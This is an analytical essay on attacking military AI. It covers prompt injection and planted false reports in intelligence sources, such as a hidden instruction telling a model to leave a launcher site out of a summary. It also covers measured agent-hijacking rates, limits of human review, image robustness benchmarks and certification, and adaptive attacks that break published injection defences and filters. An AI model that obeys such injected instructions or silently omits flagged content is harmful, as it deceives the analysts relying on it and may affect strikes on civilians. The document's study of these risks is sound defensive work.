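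*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example from targeting. Agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running searches, combine intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and posts by civilians who have noticed troops moving. An analyst receives a ranked list of targets with sources, confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm, then picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to leave, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in position. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and recalculates the expected civilian harm.

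The enemy can influence all three sources in this example without access to the other side's computers. Commanders who suspect that someone is listening can lie on the radio, as Maurin did at Pokrovsk. Their troops can park decoys where satellites will see them, and anyone can pose as a civilian online. Collectors will gather all of this in the normal course of their work.

### False facts and hidden instructions

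Suppose an artillery brigade wants its opponent to overlook the launchers it has hidden in a wood. It could publish a post, apparently from a villager, saying that the launchers left on Tuesday. If the opponent's language model repeats this in a summary, the model has worked correctly and the source is wrong. The brigade could instead use prompt injection, adding text that tells any AI system reading the post to leave the wood out of its summary. If the model complies, the model itself has failed, because it has followed a stranger's instruction as if it came from the analyst.

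The false report is an old form of deception that could also fool a human reader, whereas the hidden instruction would only make one suspicious.

False information is most likely to be retrieved when little else has been written on a subject. A planted page about an obscure village, unlike one about a capital city, may have no competition for the top places in the retrieval software's results. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, warns that such "data voids" could make Russian influence operations a long-term problem for AI. It describes an operation called Storm-1516, which spreads stories through fake witnesses, and a wider Russian effort that includes cloned Wikipedia-style sites and fake think tanks. The aims it lists are political: weakening Western support for Ukraine, swinging European elections and destabilising NATO members. Any effect on a military system would be a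 by-product, though a state that can build fake think tanks to influence voters could use the same method to mislead analysts.

Prompt injection has no close equivalent in image recognition. A vehicle detector has one fixed task and a short list of possible answers. An adversarial patch can make the detector label a launcher as a lorry or miss it entirely, but cannot give it a different task. A language model accepts any task that can be put into words, so an attacker who gets text into its input can try to set the task. The attacker may need neither a copy of the model nor any computation. Injected text also stays the same when it is copied from a web page into a database and then into a prompt, whereas RAND's digital patch stopped working when the researchers shrank it by about a tenth.

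The closest equivalent to prompt injection in image recognition is a backdoor trigger, which works only if an earlier attack has planted the backdoor. This difference depends on the type of model rather than the type of data, so a newer model that accepts both images and text may follow an instruction written on a sign in a photograph.

### Measured success rates

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early measurement of what it calls *agent hijacking*, which is indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each trial, an agent working on a legitimate task encountered data containing an attack. The attack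 succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models of its time and is now long out of date.

The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back, where the best attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The model was the same in both tests, so the 11 per cent mostly reflected the age of the attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although nobody had designed them for those. An enemy will rarely know how the other side has set up its system, so attacks that work across settings matter in war.

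Later models did much better in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan at the end of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action without any sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. An attack that made an assistant omit a launcher site from an intelligence summary would work in much the same way.

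Every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a one-step attack, because the competitors had the unusual advantages of reading the whole conversation before writing the attack and knowing exactly which action they had to trigger. But the rates average over everyone who entered, including beginners, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A professional team with the same access might well do better than 8.5 per cent.

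Results from later in 2026 depend heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described a similar divide. Attacks typed directly to GPT-5.6 seldom worked, but attacks worked more often when they arrived through tools and through outside content, which takes up most of an intelligence assistant's time.

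In September, Anthropic called Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The company's prompt injection tests included a filter from its commercial products that can hand a request to an older model, so a military installation without that filter could get different results. Gray Swan held further rounds of its competition in April, June, July and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Frequent rounds are necessary because a score against last year's attacks soon becomes as uninformative as CAISI's 11 per cent.

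### What repetition does to a small chance

An attack that seldom works can still succeed if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.63$$

or about 63 per cent. Repetition can cost the attacker very little. Anthropic points out that the same malicious email, sent to a thousand inboxes, can compromise every agent that summarises it. A planted report on a busy front may likewise turn up in the answers to hundreds of analysts' questions.

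Measurements contradict the formula's strong assumption that attempts are independent. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, and VentureBeat gives figures for up to 200 attempts on Opus 4.6. Neither set of results is close to what the formula predicts.

| Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
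| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| The same, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% after 200 | Not calculable |

Eight independent attempts, each with a 17.8 per cent chance of success, would have been enough to reach the 78.6 per cent achieved with 200 real ones. The gap probably arises because the average mixes easy cases with nearly impossible ones, and repetition helps little with either. In the extreme case, a 1 per cent average could mean that the attack always works on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. Repeating it 100 times on the same task would then still give a 1 per cent chance of success, compared with 63 per cent if the attempts were independent. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, unless the attacker can use each failure to improve the next attempt.

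Every attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice. Suppose that each one has a probability *p* of succeeding and a separate probability *d* of alerting someone, who then removes the document. The chance that the attack succeeds first is

$$\frac{p}{p+d}$$

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding (*p*) and a 1 per cent chance of being detected (*d*), an attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens will succeed half the time. If *d* rises to 9 per cent, the attacker succeeds at most one time in ten, however many attempts they plan. A model that flags suspicious instructions to the analyst, rather than silently ignoring them, would raise *d*. Published success rates do not include the chance of detection, although it may matter as much to an army as the success rate.

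### Does corrupting data become a strategy?

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy. As evidence of that spread, they cite decision-support systems that guide logistics, disinformation and cyber operations, and reports that even Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. They also expect serious consequences for civilian uses of data.

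The argument holds only if commanders act on the AI's output, opponents can corrupt its data, and nobody catches the corruption in time.

There is good evidence that US commanders rely on AI. Kane and Chaudhry say that the opening of the Iran campaign ran at more than twice the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also warn that operators who do not trust a system will bypass it. This suggests that corrupting data can help an attacker even when the corruption is discovered. If an army finds a few planted reports and stops trusting its system altogether, the attacker has gained a good deal without deceiving anyone further.

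Opponents' access to the data is harder to judge, because the most important US systems run on classified networks. These networks provide some protection, because an outsider cannot log in, query the model or see which attempts worked. An injected instruction to email files to an outside address should also fail, because a properly isolated network has no route to that address. Many of the harmful actions in the civilian tests, such as sending phishing emails or downloading a program from the internet, would be impossible for the same reason.

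A classified network restricts who can connect to it, but intelligence about an enemy has to come from outside. *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) states that the vast majority of the data and analysis feeding the US military's AI systems concerns enemy forces. The enemy has more control over that subject than over any other. If an intercept or web page contains an instruction to leave something out of a summary, the instruction is copied onto the network with it and needs no outside connection to work.

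Attackers can also practise outside the network on the public models that, as Elbaum points out, underlie the Pentagon's systems. In May 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. An attacker may therefore not know which model will read the document, but this uncertainty offers limited protection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, though not the other way round. CAISI has also found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones, which is a problem for the PLA because it has requested DeepSeek models.

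Even so, a planted document has to pass several stages. Someone must collect it, the software must retrieve it, the model must follow it, and the reviewer must miss the result. The competition measured mainly the model's response, because the organisers had already put the document in front of it. With invented chances of 50 per cent for collection, 20 per cent for retrieval and 50 per cent for review, and the competition's average success rate of about 3 per cent, the overall chance is

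$$0.5\times0.2\times0.03\times0.5=0.0015$$

or about one in 670. An attacker can improve the odds by planting hundreds of documents, but this gives the other side's counter-intelligence officers hundreds of chances to find one. As with a planted backdoor, a commander could not safely time an offensive by it.

False facts strengthen Bresnick and Probasco's case because they work even on a model that functions perfectly. Such facts have a much higher than 3 per cent chance of succeeding at the third stage, since the model's job is to repeat what its sources say. Radio deception and dummy vehicles already reach classified systems through ordinary collection. Whether data corruption counts as a new strategy therefore depends partly on how the term is defined. Armies have always fed their enemies false reports, but AI changes the number of reports one system can absorb and the speed at which it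 can turn them into targets.

There is little public evidence that anyone has deliberately corrupted a military language model's sources. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) gives a plausible warning, but cites no incident, that when an analyst asks an AI assistant about the South China Sea, an adversary's influence operation may already have shaped the answer. Such corruption might also begin before a war. Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* argues that the law of armed conflict can handle data poisoning fairly well once fighting has begun, and that the legal difficulty lies in the period before. That period is also when an attacker has the most time to build up a believable source.

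### What a reviewer can check in the time available

Armies usually answer these worries by pointing to the person who approves each target. How much that person can check depends on the time they have. The Iran campaign produced roughly 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The real number of officers is not public, but if 20 had shared the work around the clock, each could have spent about 29 minutes on a target. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book, *Project Maven*, for a later pace of 5,000 targets in a day, which would leave the same 20 officers under six minutes per target.

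Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting process. If the same staff review each target at three stages, the time for each review falls from six minutes to two. In two minutes an officer can open a cited document or look at a picture, but cannot usually find an independent source. The checks also work differently against the two attacks.

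| Check | Against a false fact in a source | Against a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cited document | Fails, because the document supports the summary | May reveal the instruction, or show that the summary is wrong |
| Find an independent source | Works, unless the attacker planted that one too | Exposes a false claim, but only by luck an omission |
| Read everything the model read | Helps only if another document contradicts the false one | Works, but takes as long as doing the analysis by hand |
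| Read the log of the agent's actions | Shows nothing unusual | Can show an unexpected action |

Omissions are especially hard to catch because they leave nothing on the screen for the reviewer to question. Dziemian and colleagues consider logs and models' written reasoning too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, while Rosen and Anderson-Samways want armies to preserve both. The two positions are compatible, because investigators could spend a month on records that an officer with six minutes has no time to use.

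Reviewers may also check less than they could because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect this bias to be worse when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation. Kane and Chaudhry add that fluent text with precise coordinates encourages reviewers to defer to it. An attacker can also exploit confirmation bias by planting reports that agree with what the reviewer already expects.

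A commander could have a separate team recheck a random sample of targets from scratch. If the team rechecked 5 per cent of targets, and one corrupted source had affected 40 of them, the chance that at least one would fall in the sample is

$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 0.87$$

The team would still have to recognise the error and finish before the strikes. Sampling is also a poor defence if the attacker cares about only one site, because the team has a 5 per cent chance of looking at it.

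In February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The case raises the question of what review can catch when nobody has tampered with anything. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. No one has alleged an attack on the data, and the public record does not establish what part, if any, a language model played.

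The case is therefore not strictly evidence about adversarial robustness. But if the press reports are right, it bears on whether someone will catch bad data in time, because an outdated record and a planted one can look alike to the officer who opens them. The warnings, if they were given as reported, imply that some people had reason to doubt the target and that the process failed to use what they knew. More time for each reviewer would not have fixed that. A rule against striking on old imagery might catch an outdated record, but an attacker can put a recent date on a false one.

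## What academic robustness benchmarks measure

There is little public record of attacks on military AI, so a company that wants to convince an army that its vehicle recogniser is robust will probably quote a laboratory score. Most such scores come from a test that researchers have run in much the same form since about 2018. An attacker makes small changes to stored photographs, and the tester counts how often the model still labels them correctly.

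### The standard problem

The attack of 2013 fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. In the benchmark, the rules fix the size of the change and the attacker looks for the most harmful change of that size. The limit is the *perturbation budget*. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the attacker's problem and the developer's as a single formula:

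$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner part, the attacker takes a picture *x* with the correct label *y* and chooses the change *δ*, within the budget *ε*, that makes the loss *L* as large as possible. The developer then chooses the model's parameters *θ* to minimise the average of those worst losses over the dataset *D*.

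The double bars stand for a *norm*, a rule for measuring the overall size of a change. Benchmarks mostly use two:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, which combines changes across the whole image.

A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each number up or down by as much as eight steps, or 3.1 per cent of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change every value at once, and a picture from CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs that RAND also used, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072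 values. A small black sticker in one corner would normally break the rules because it would change some values by more than eight steps.

The usual ℓ2 budget for the same pictures is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 steps per value if spread evenly. Changing every value by the full eight steps would have an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the limit, so models tend to score higher on the ℓ2 test.

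Computing the worst change exactly is too hard for any model of useful size, so researchers approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). PGD starts from a random change within the budget and works out, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves every value a little in that direction, pulls back any that has passed the limit, and repeats.

### Training against the attack

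*Adversarial training* runs a short PGD attack against the current model on each batch of pictures, then adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered pictures. With the usual ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

Faster versions of adversarial training take fewer steps, but the model can abruptly lose its robustness during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs on CIFAR-10 and labelled 50.45 per cent of attacked pictures correctly. Four runs are too few to rule out collapse.

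More training data and computing power improve robustness, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic pictures, whereas CIFAR-10 itself contains 60,000. From the trend across many models, they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level with the methods of 2024 would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's best processors.

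They then showed people some of the attacked pictures and estimated that people would also get only about 90 per cent right. In the other 10 per cent, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, people no longer saw a horse in a picture labelled "horse". The human study was small, but if its result holds, the benchmark counts some answers as wrong that most people would accept, and a perfect score is impossible.

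### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Researchers adopted a fixed test because earlier tests had been unreliable. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and circumvented seven. Many of these defences interfered with the attacker's calculation without making the model much harder to fool. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before the model processes it. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so PGD fails because it can't find a direction that raises the loss. An attacker who knows about the rounding can make the attack work again by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the direction.

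Croce and Hein introduced a standard attack, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a defence can't look good just because someone tuned the attack badly. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. Another searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The last tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it still works when a defence hides the gradient. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly after all four attacks.

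Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on this test. A model can survive AutoAttack and still fail against something cleverer, so the leaderboard also gives the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. These are some entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from RobustBench in April 2026:

| Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
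| The leader, from Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with an add-on called MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A 2021 defence based on differential equations | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| An early adversarially trained model, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| A model with no defence | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |

When tested with AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse appeared to improve the leading model's score by 1.6 percentage points. An adaptive attack designed against MeanSparse lowered the score to 0.6 points below the original model's. Similarly, an adaptive attack lowered the 2021 defence's score by seven points. Near the bottom of the leaderboard, four models that their designers had presented as defended score less than 1.5 per cent.

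Scores are lower when there are more categories. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the top model in RobustBench's ranking classifies 75.22 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 42.66 per cent under the strongest known attack. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs tested with a budget of 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a top AutoAttack score of 62.12 per cent. That model also uses MeanSparse, so an adaptive attack might lower its score.

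Bunzel reviewed 186 RobustBench models in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. Stronger results exist elsewhere. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0 per cent on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports 76.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 for the leading model fitted with a new final stage. Its designers had to write their own attack because the new stage disrupts the standard one. Given what happened to MeanSparse, that figure needs to be confirmed with an attack written by someone else.

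The fixed test lets researchers compare defences from different countries, because everyone uses the same pictures, budget and attack. The attacker knows the whole model, so a defence can't score well by relying on secrecy, which a spy or a captured drone could end. The test also runs automatically, whereas an expert may need weeks to design an adaptive attack. According to RobustBench's website, adaptive tests have been very useful, but nobody can standardise them because each one is different by definition.

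Using a fixed test means excluding some designs. Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that use randomness when they answer, and models that solve a new optimisation problem for each image, because AutoAttack would often overestimate their robustness. A supplier whose military system uses such an optimisation process to clean up each image before recognising anything therefore could not learn from the leaderboard whether the system is robust.

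### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes than undefended models on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with undefended ones and found that the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model, which scores 99.5 per cent. Against undefended models of the same or similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points. On CIFAR-100 the two gaps were 29.5 and 17.5 points. The 7.6 and 17.5 point gaps are approximate, because about half of the comparisons behind them use a related model where nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

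Whether this cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Let *q* be the share of pictures under attack, and suppose that the best undefended model gets all of those wrong. The leading robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if

$$q>\frac{0.9950-0.9368}{(0.9950-0.9368)+0.7371}\approx 0.073$$

or about 7 per cent of pictures. Compared with the undefended model on the leaderboard, which is a weaker design, the threshold is only 1.5 per cent. An army would probably accept the cost at lower rates than these, because the opponent will attack the pictures that matter most. On the other hand, few real attackers could fool the undefended model every time, and that raises the threshold.

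### Certified robustness

AutoAttack can show that a model fails, but it cannot prove that it will withstand every attack. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the model's label for a given picture. *Randomised smoothing* is the certification method that works with the widest range of models.

The software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common label. If an attacker shifts the original picture slightly, the new set of noisy copies will overlap heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change by much. A large enough majority therefore survives any small shift. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the distance within which the label is safe as

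$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p_A* is a cautiously low estimate of the leading label's share of the vote, and *p_B* is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius *r* is an ℓ2 distance.

With noise of 0.25 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1,

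$$r=\frac{0.25}{2}\,(1.2816+1.2816)\approx 0.32$$

Now suppose that an opponent covers part of the scene with a patch that occupies 50 by 50 pixels and shifts each of its 7,500 colour values by 0.5. The size of that change is

$$0.5\times\sqrt{50\times50\times3}\approx 43$$

about 135 times the certified radius. In fact, shifting just one colour value of one pixel by 0.5 would already go beyond 0.32. Outside the radius the model may still be right, but the guarantee no longer applies.

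Adding more noise does not solve this. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, the certified radius is only about 0.95 at 99.9 per cent confidence, even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. Certifying a radius of 43 with the same unanimous vote would take a standard deviation of about 11, which would make the picture unrecognisable because pixel values run only from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

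Exact methods calculate the full range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce. They need a lot of computing power and restrict the model's design. RobustBench lists one such model from 2020, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent and an AutoAttack score of 32.64 per cent. The true robust accuracy must lie between the two, an unusually narrow range. But the model labels only 44.73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly.

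Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works for Australia's defence research agency, argue that certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security. Their main objection is that a certificate shows that a label is stable but not that it is correct. If an opponent has already altered a picture so that the model labels a launcher as a lorry, the model may certify the wrong label. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label with 75 per cent of the vote and would therefore certify every result.

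A certificate in one norm can also be very weak in another. If every value in a picture changes at once, an ℓ2 radius of 0.32 covers changes of at most 0.32/√*d* per value, where *d* is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 picture that is 1.5 brightness steps, compared with the benchmark's eight. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels it is a fifth of a step, smaller than any change an ordinary image file can store. Rotating a picture may cause a large ℓ2 change but leave the scene recognisable, so these certificates are unlikely to cover rotation. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns which nearby changes are not worth trying.

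Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can still improve security, but they worry that buyers will read "certified" as "safe" and neglect other protections. The mathematics is sound, so the seriousness of this problem depends on the buyer. An engineer who knows that the radius is 0.32 can use the guarantee sensibly, but a procurement officer who sees only the word "certified" may not think to ask for the radius.

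### How the benchmark differs from a military attack

The table compares the CIFAR-10 test with the hypothetical artillery brigade that wants to hide its launchers from a drone's detector.

| | Benchmark | Artillery brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | The detector leaves a launcher unmarked for a whole pass |
| Knowledge | The complete model | An older version of the detector and the name of its base model |
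| Permitted change | Up to eight steps in every value of the picture | Anything on or around the launcher, but nothing elsewhere in the scene |
| Attempts | Many computed trials on the exact picture | About a dozen designs a season, each finished before the drone arrives |
| Cost | Computing time only | A month of specialists' work, then $300 and two hours per launcher |
| Sensor | None, because the attack alters the stored file | A moving camera, with changes in distance, light and weather |
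| Unit scored | One picture | One pass, or the mission it supports |
| Defender's response | None | The operator can look again, send another drone or have the model retrained |

Some of these differences favour the benchmark's attacker and others favour the brigade. The brigade cannot adjust its pattern to suit a particular photograph, but it can throw a net over the whole launcher, a change far larger than eight steps. A robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent could therefore underestimate performance in the field against opponents who must rely on computed patterns, and greatly overestimate it against opponents with nets.

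The usefulness of a single-image score also depends on how often the sensor photographs the target. A drone gets many looks at a launcher during a pass, but a satellite may get only one in a day, so a single-image score is closer to what the army needs to know for satellite images.

### A case from satellite imagery

Researchers now apply the same kind of test to tasks that resemble intelligence work. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, August 2026) tests software that compares two overhead pictures of the same place taken at different times. The software marks what has changed and identifies the land cover before and after, such as cropland that has become buildings. An analyst could use it to look for new construction.

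The study attacked six models on four public datasets, with resolutions from 10 centimetres to 30 metres per pixel. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could change both pictures by up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and counts a changed area as correct only if the model also identifies the land cover. The models' average scores fell from between 61.5 and 76.0 without an attack to between 8.0 and 11.3 under attack.

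| What happened to the pictures | Average fall in the score |
|---|---|
| Random noise within the same limit | 0.02 to 0.05% |
| A random shift of at most one pixel | 1.4 to 3.2% |
| An attack computed on a different model | 4.4% |
| An attack computed on the model itself | 88.1% |

Most of the noise was much weaker than the limit allowed, so it was a mild test. Even so, the models were clearly vulnerable to computed changes rather than to small disturbances in general. Altering only one of the two pictures still cut the score by 53 to 73 per cent, so an untouched picture in the archive offers limited protection.

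The models still noticed change despite the low scores. Their ability to locate changes fell by only 23 to 32 per cent, because this attack mainly corrupted the description of what had changed. An analyst might still see the marked location, open the pictures and recognise the building site. But when Yu and colleagues aimed the attack at the location of the changes instead, as an opponent trying to hide construction would, that ability fell by 70 to 86 per cent.

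The most important result for defence is that attacks reduced a model's score by 88.1 per cent when computed on that model, but typically by only 4.4 per cent when computed on a different one. A 4.4 per cent reduction would lower a score of 75 to about 72. The difference was much smaller in RAND's small CIFAR-10 experiment, at only ten percentage points. The best transfer in the study, 26.6 per cent, was between two models built on the same image-processing component, which should concern an army that adapts a public base model.

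Yu and colleagues warn against treating weak transfer as security, because they did not try techniques designed to improve transfer and their attacker could not query the target. They also state that their test does not represent physical changes to a scene. Painting a building site could not shift every pixel of a satellite image by two steps in the required direction, so an attacker would have to alter the data after the satellite had collected it.

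### Does the exercise need a real attacker?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues proposed, as a minimum standard, that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should be able to describe at least one convincing situation in which a real attacker would face those rules. They wanted researchers to favour situations with some basis in the real world, but did not ask them to ignore future threats.

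The 8/255 budget can pass this test with some difficulty. For example, an intruder might alter pictures on the link between a ground station and the computer that runs a recogniser. Analysts see the same pictures as the model, so the intruder wants a change that nobody will notice. This is fairly close to the benchmark if the intruder has also stolen the model. But someone who can rewrite the picture could erase the launcher and fill the gap with grass, which needs no knowledge of the model and would fool the analysts as well. The small budget makes most sense if someone compares the altered picture with another copy and would notice a missing launcher but not a faint change in brightness.

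Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues titled their 2023 critique *“Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients”*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. The people behind the phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe did not use gradients either.

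*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to software that monitors a network for intruders. An outsider cannot see such a model's gradients and usually cannot query it. The traffic features it uses are also linked, so an intruder who alters one tends to alter others. The researchers conclude that simple changes made blindly are the most practical attack, and that most defences against gradient methods add a lot of overhead for little benefit.

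This evidence is suggestive but incomplete for armies. It comes mainly from commercial systems, where criminals can make money with simple tricks and have no reason to hire specialists. An intelligence service has more money and patience, and may care about a single target. A successful computed attack would also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary error, so such attacks are probably under-represented in the known cases.

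Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as "necessary but not sufficient", and defenders of the benchmark do not claim that it resembles a real attack. They argue that if a change of eight brightness steps can make a model misclassify a tank, nobody has grounds to trust it against an opponent who can do more. Researchers also have to start with a problem they can define, and the years of broken defences suggest that even this one was hard to solve.

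Passing the benchmark is strictly necessary only against an opponent who can do everything the benchmark's attacker can do, and more. An intruder with the model and access to the picture is such an opponent. The brigade is not, because it cannot change the pixels around its launcher. A recogniser could therefore fail the benchmark completely and still find every launcher the brigade tries to hide. Failure does show that the model relies partly on features a person would not use, so its supplier would need other evidence that those features will remain reliable under mud, nets and paint.

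Some evidence suggests that protection against one kind of small change carries over to others. The billion-parameter ImageNet model was trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, but it also beat earlier models of its type by about 14 percentage points on ℓ2 changes and 13 on ℓ1 changes, which are measured by the total amount of alteration. All three are small changes to a stored file, so tests outside the benchmark are needed to show whether the protection extends to printed patterns and bad weather.

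## Whether robustness gained in the laboratory holds in the field

A laboratory result has *field validity* if it holds under operational conditions. A supplier may report that its vehicle recogniser still labels 70 per cent of pictures correctly under the standard attack, but an army wants to know how many launchers the system will find over a real front line. Five things change between the laboratory and the field, and any of them can invalidate a good score.

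| What changes | In the laboratory | At the front |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's strength | A fixed attack, often older than the defence | Someone who studies the defence and keeps trying |
| The kind of attack | The kind the model trained against | Anything the opponent can afford |
| Natural conditions | Pictures from the same source as the training data | New weather, terrain and sensors |
| The thing under attack | One model, scored on single inputs | A model with tracking software, a display and a crew |
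| Time | Both sides stand still | Both sides adapt |

The score does not necessarily fall at every step. A whole system can be more robust than the model inside it, so an army cannot estimate robustness in the field just by making five deductions from the supplier's figure.

### A stronger attacker

The best recent evidence on stronger attackers concerns language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against *jailbreaks*, in which users write prompts to get around the restrictions set by a model's owner. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tried a fixed list of known attacks or an automatic search that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks with plenty of computing power, and succeeded more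 than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

| Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Marking the trusted text, or repeating the user's request (two defences) | Above 95% |
| Extra training against prompt injection (MetaSecAlign) | 96% |
| Filters that screen for attacks (four defences) | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
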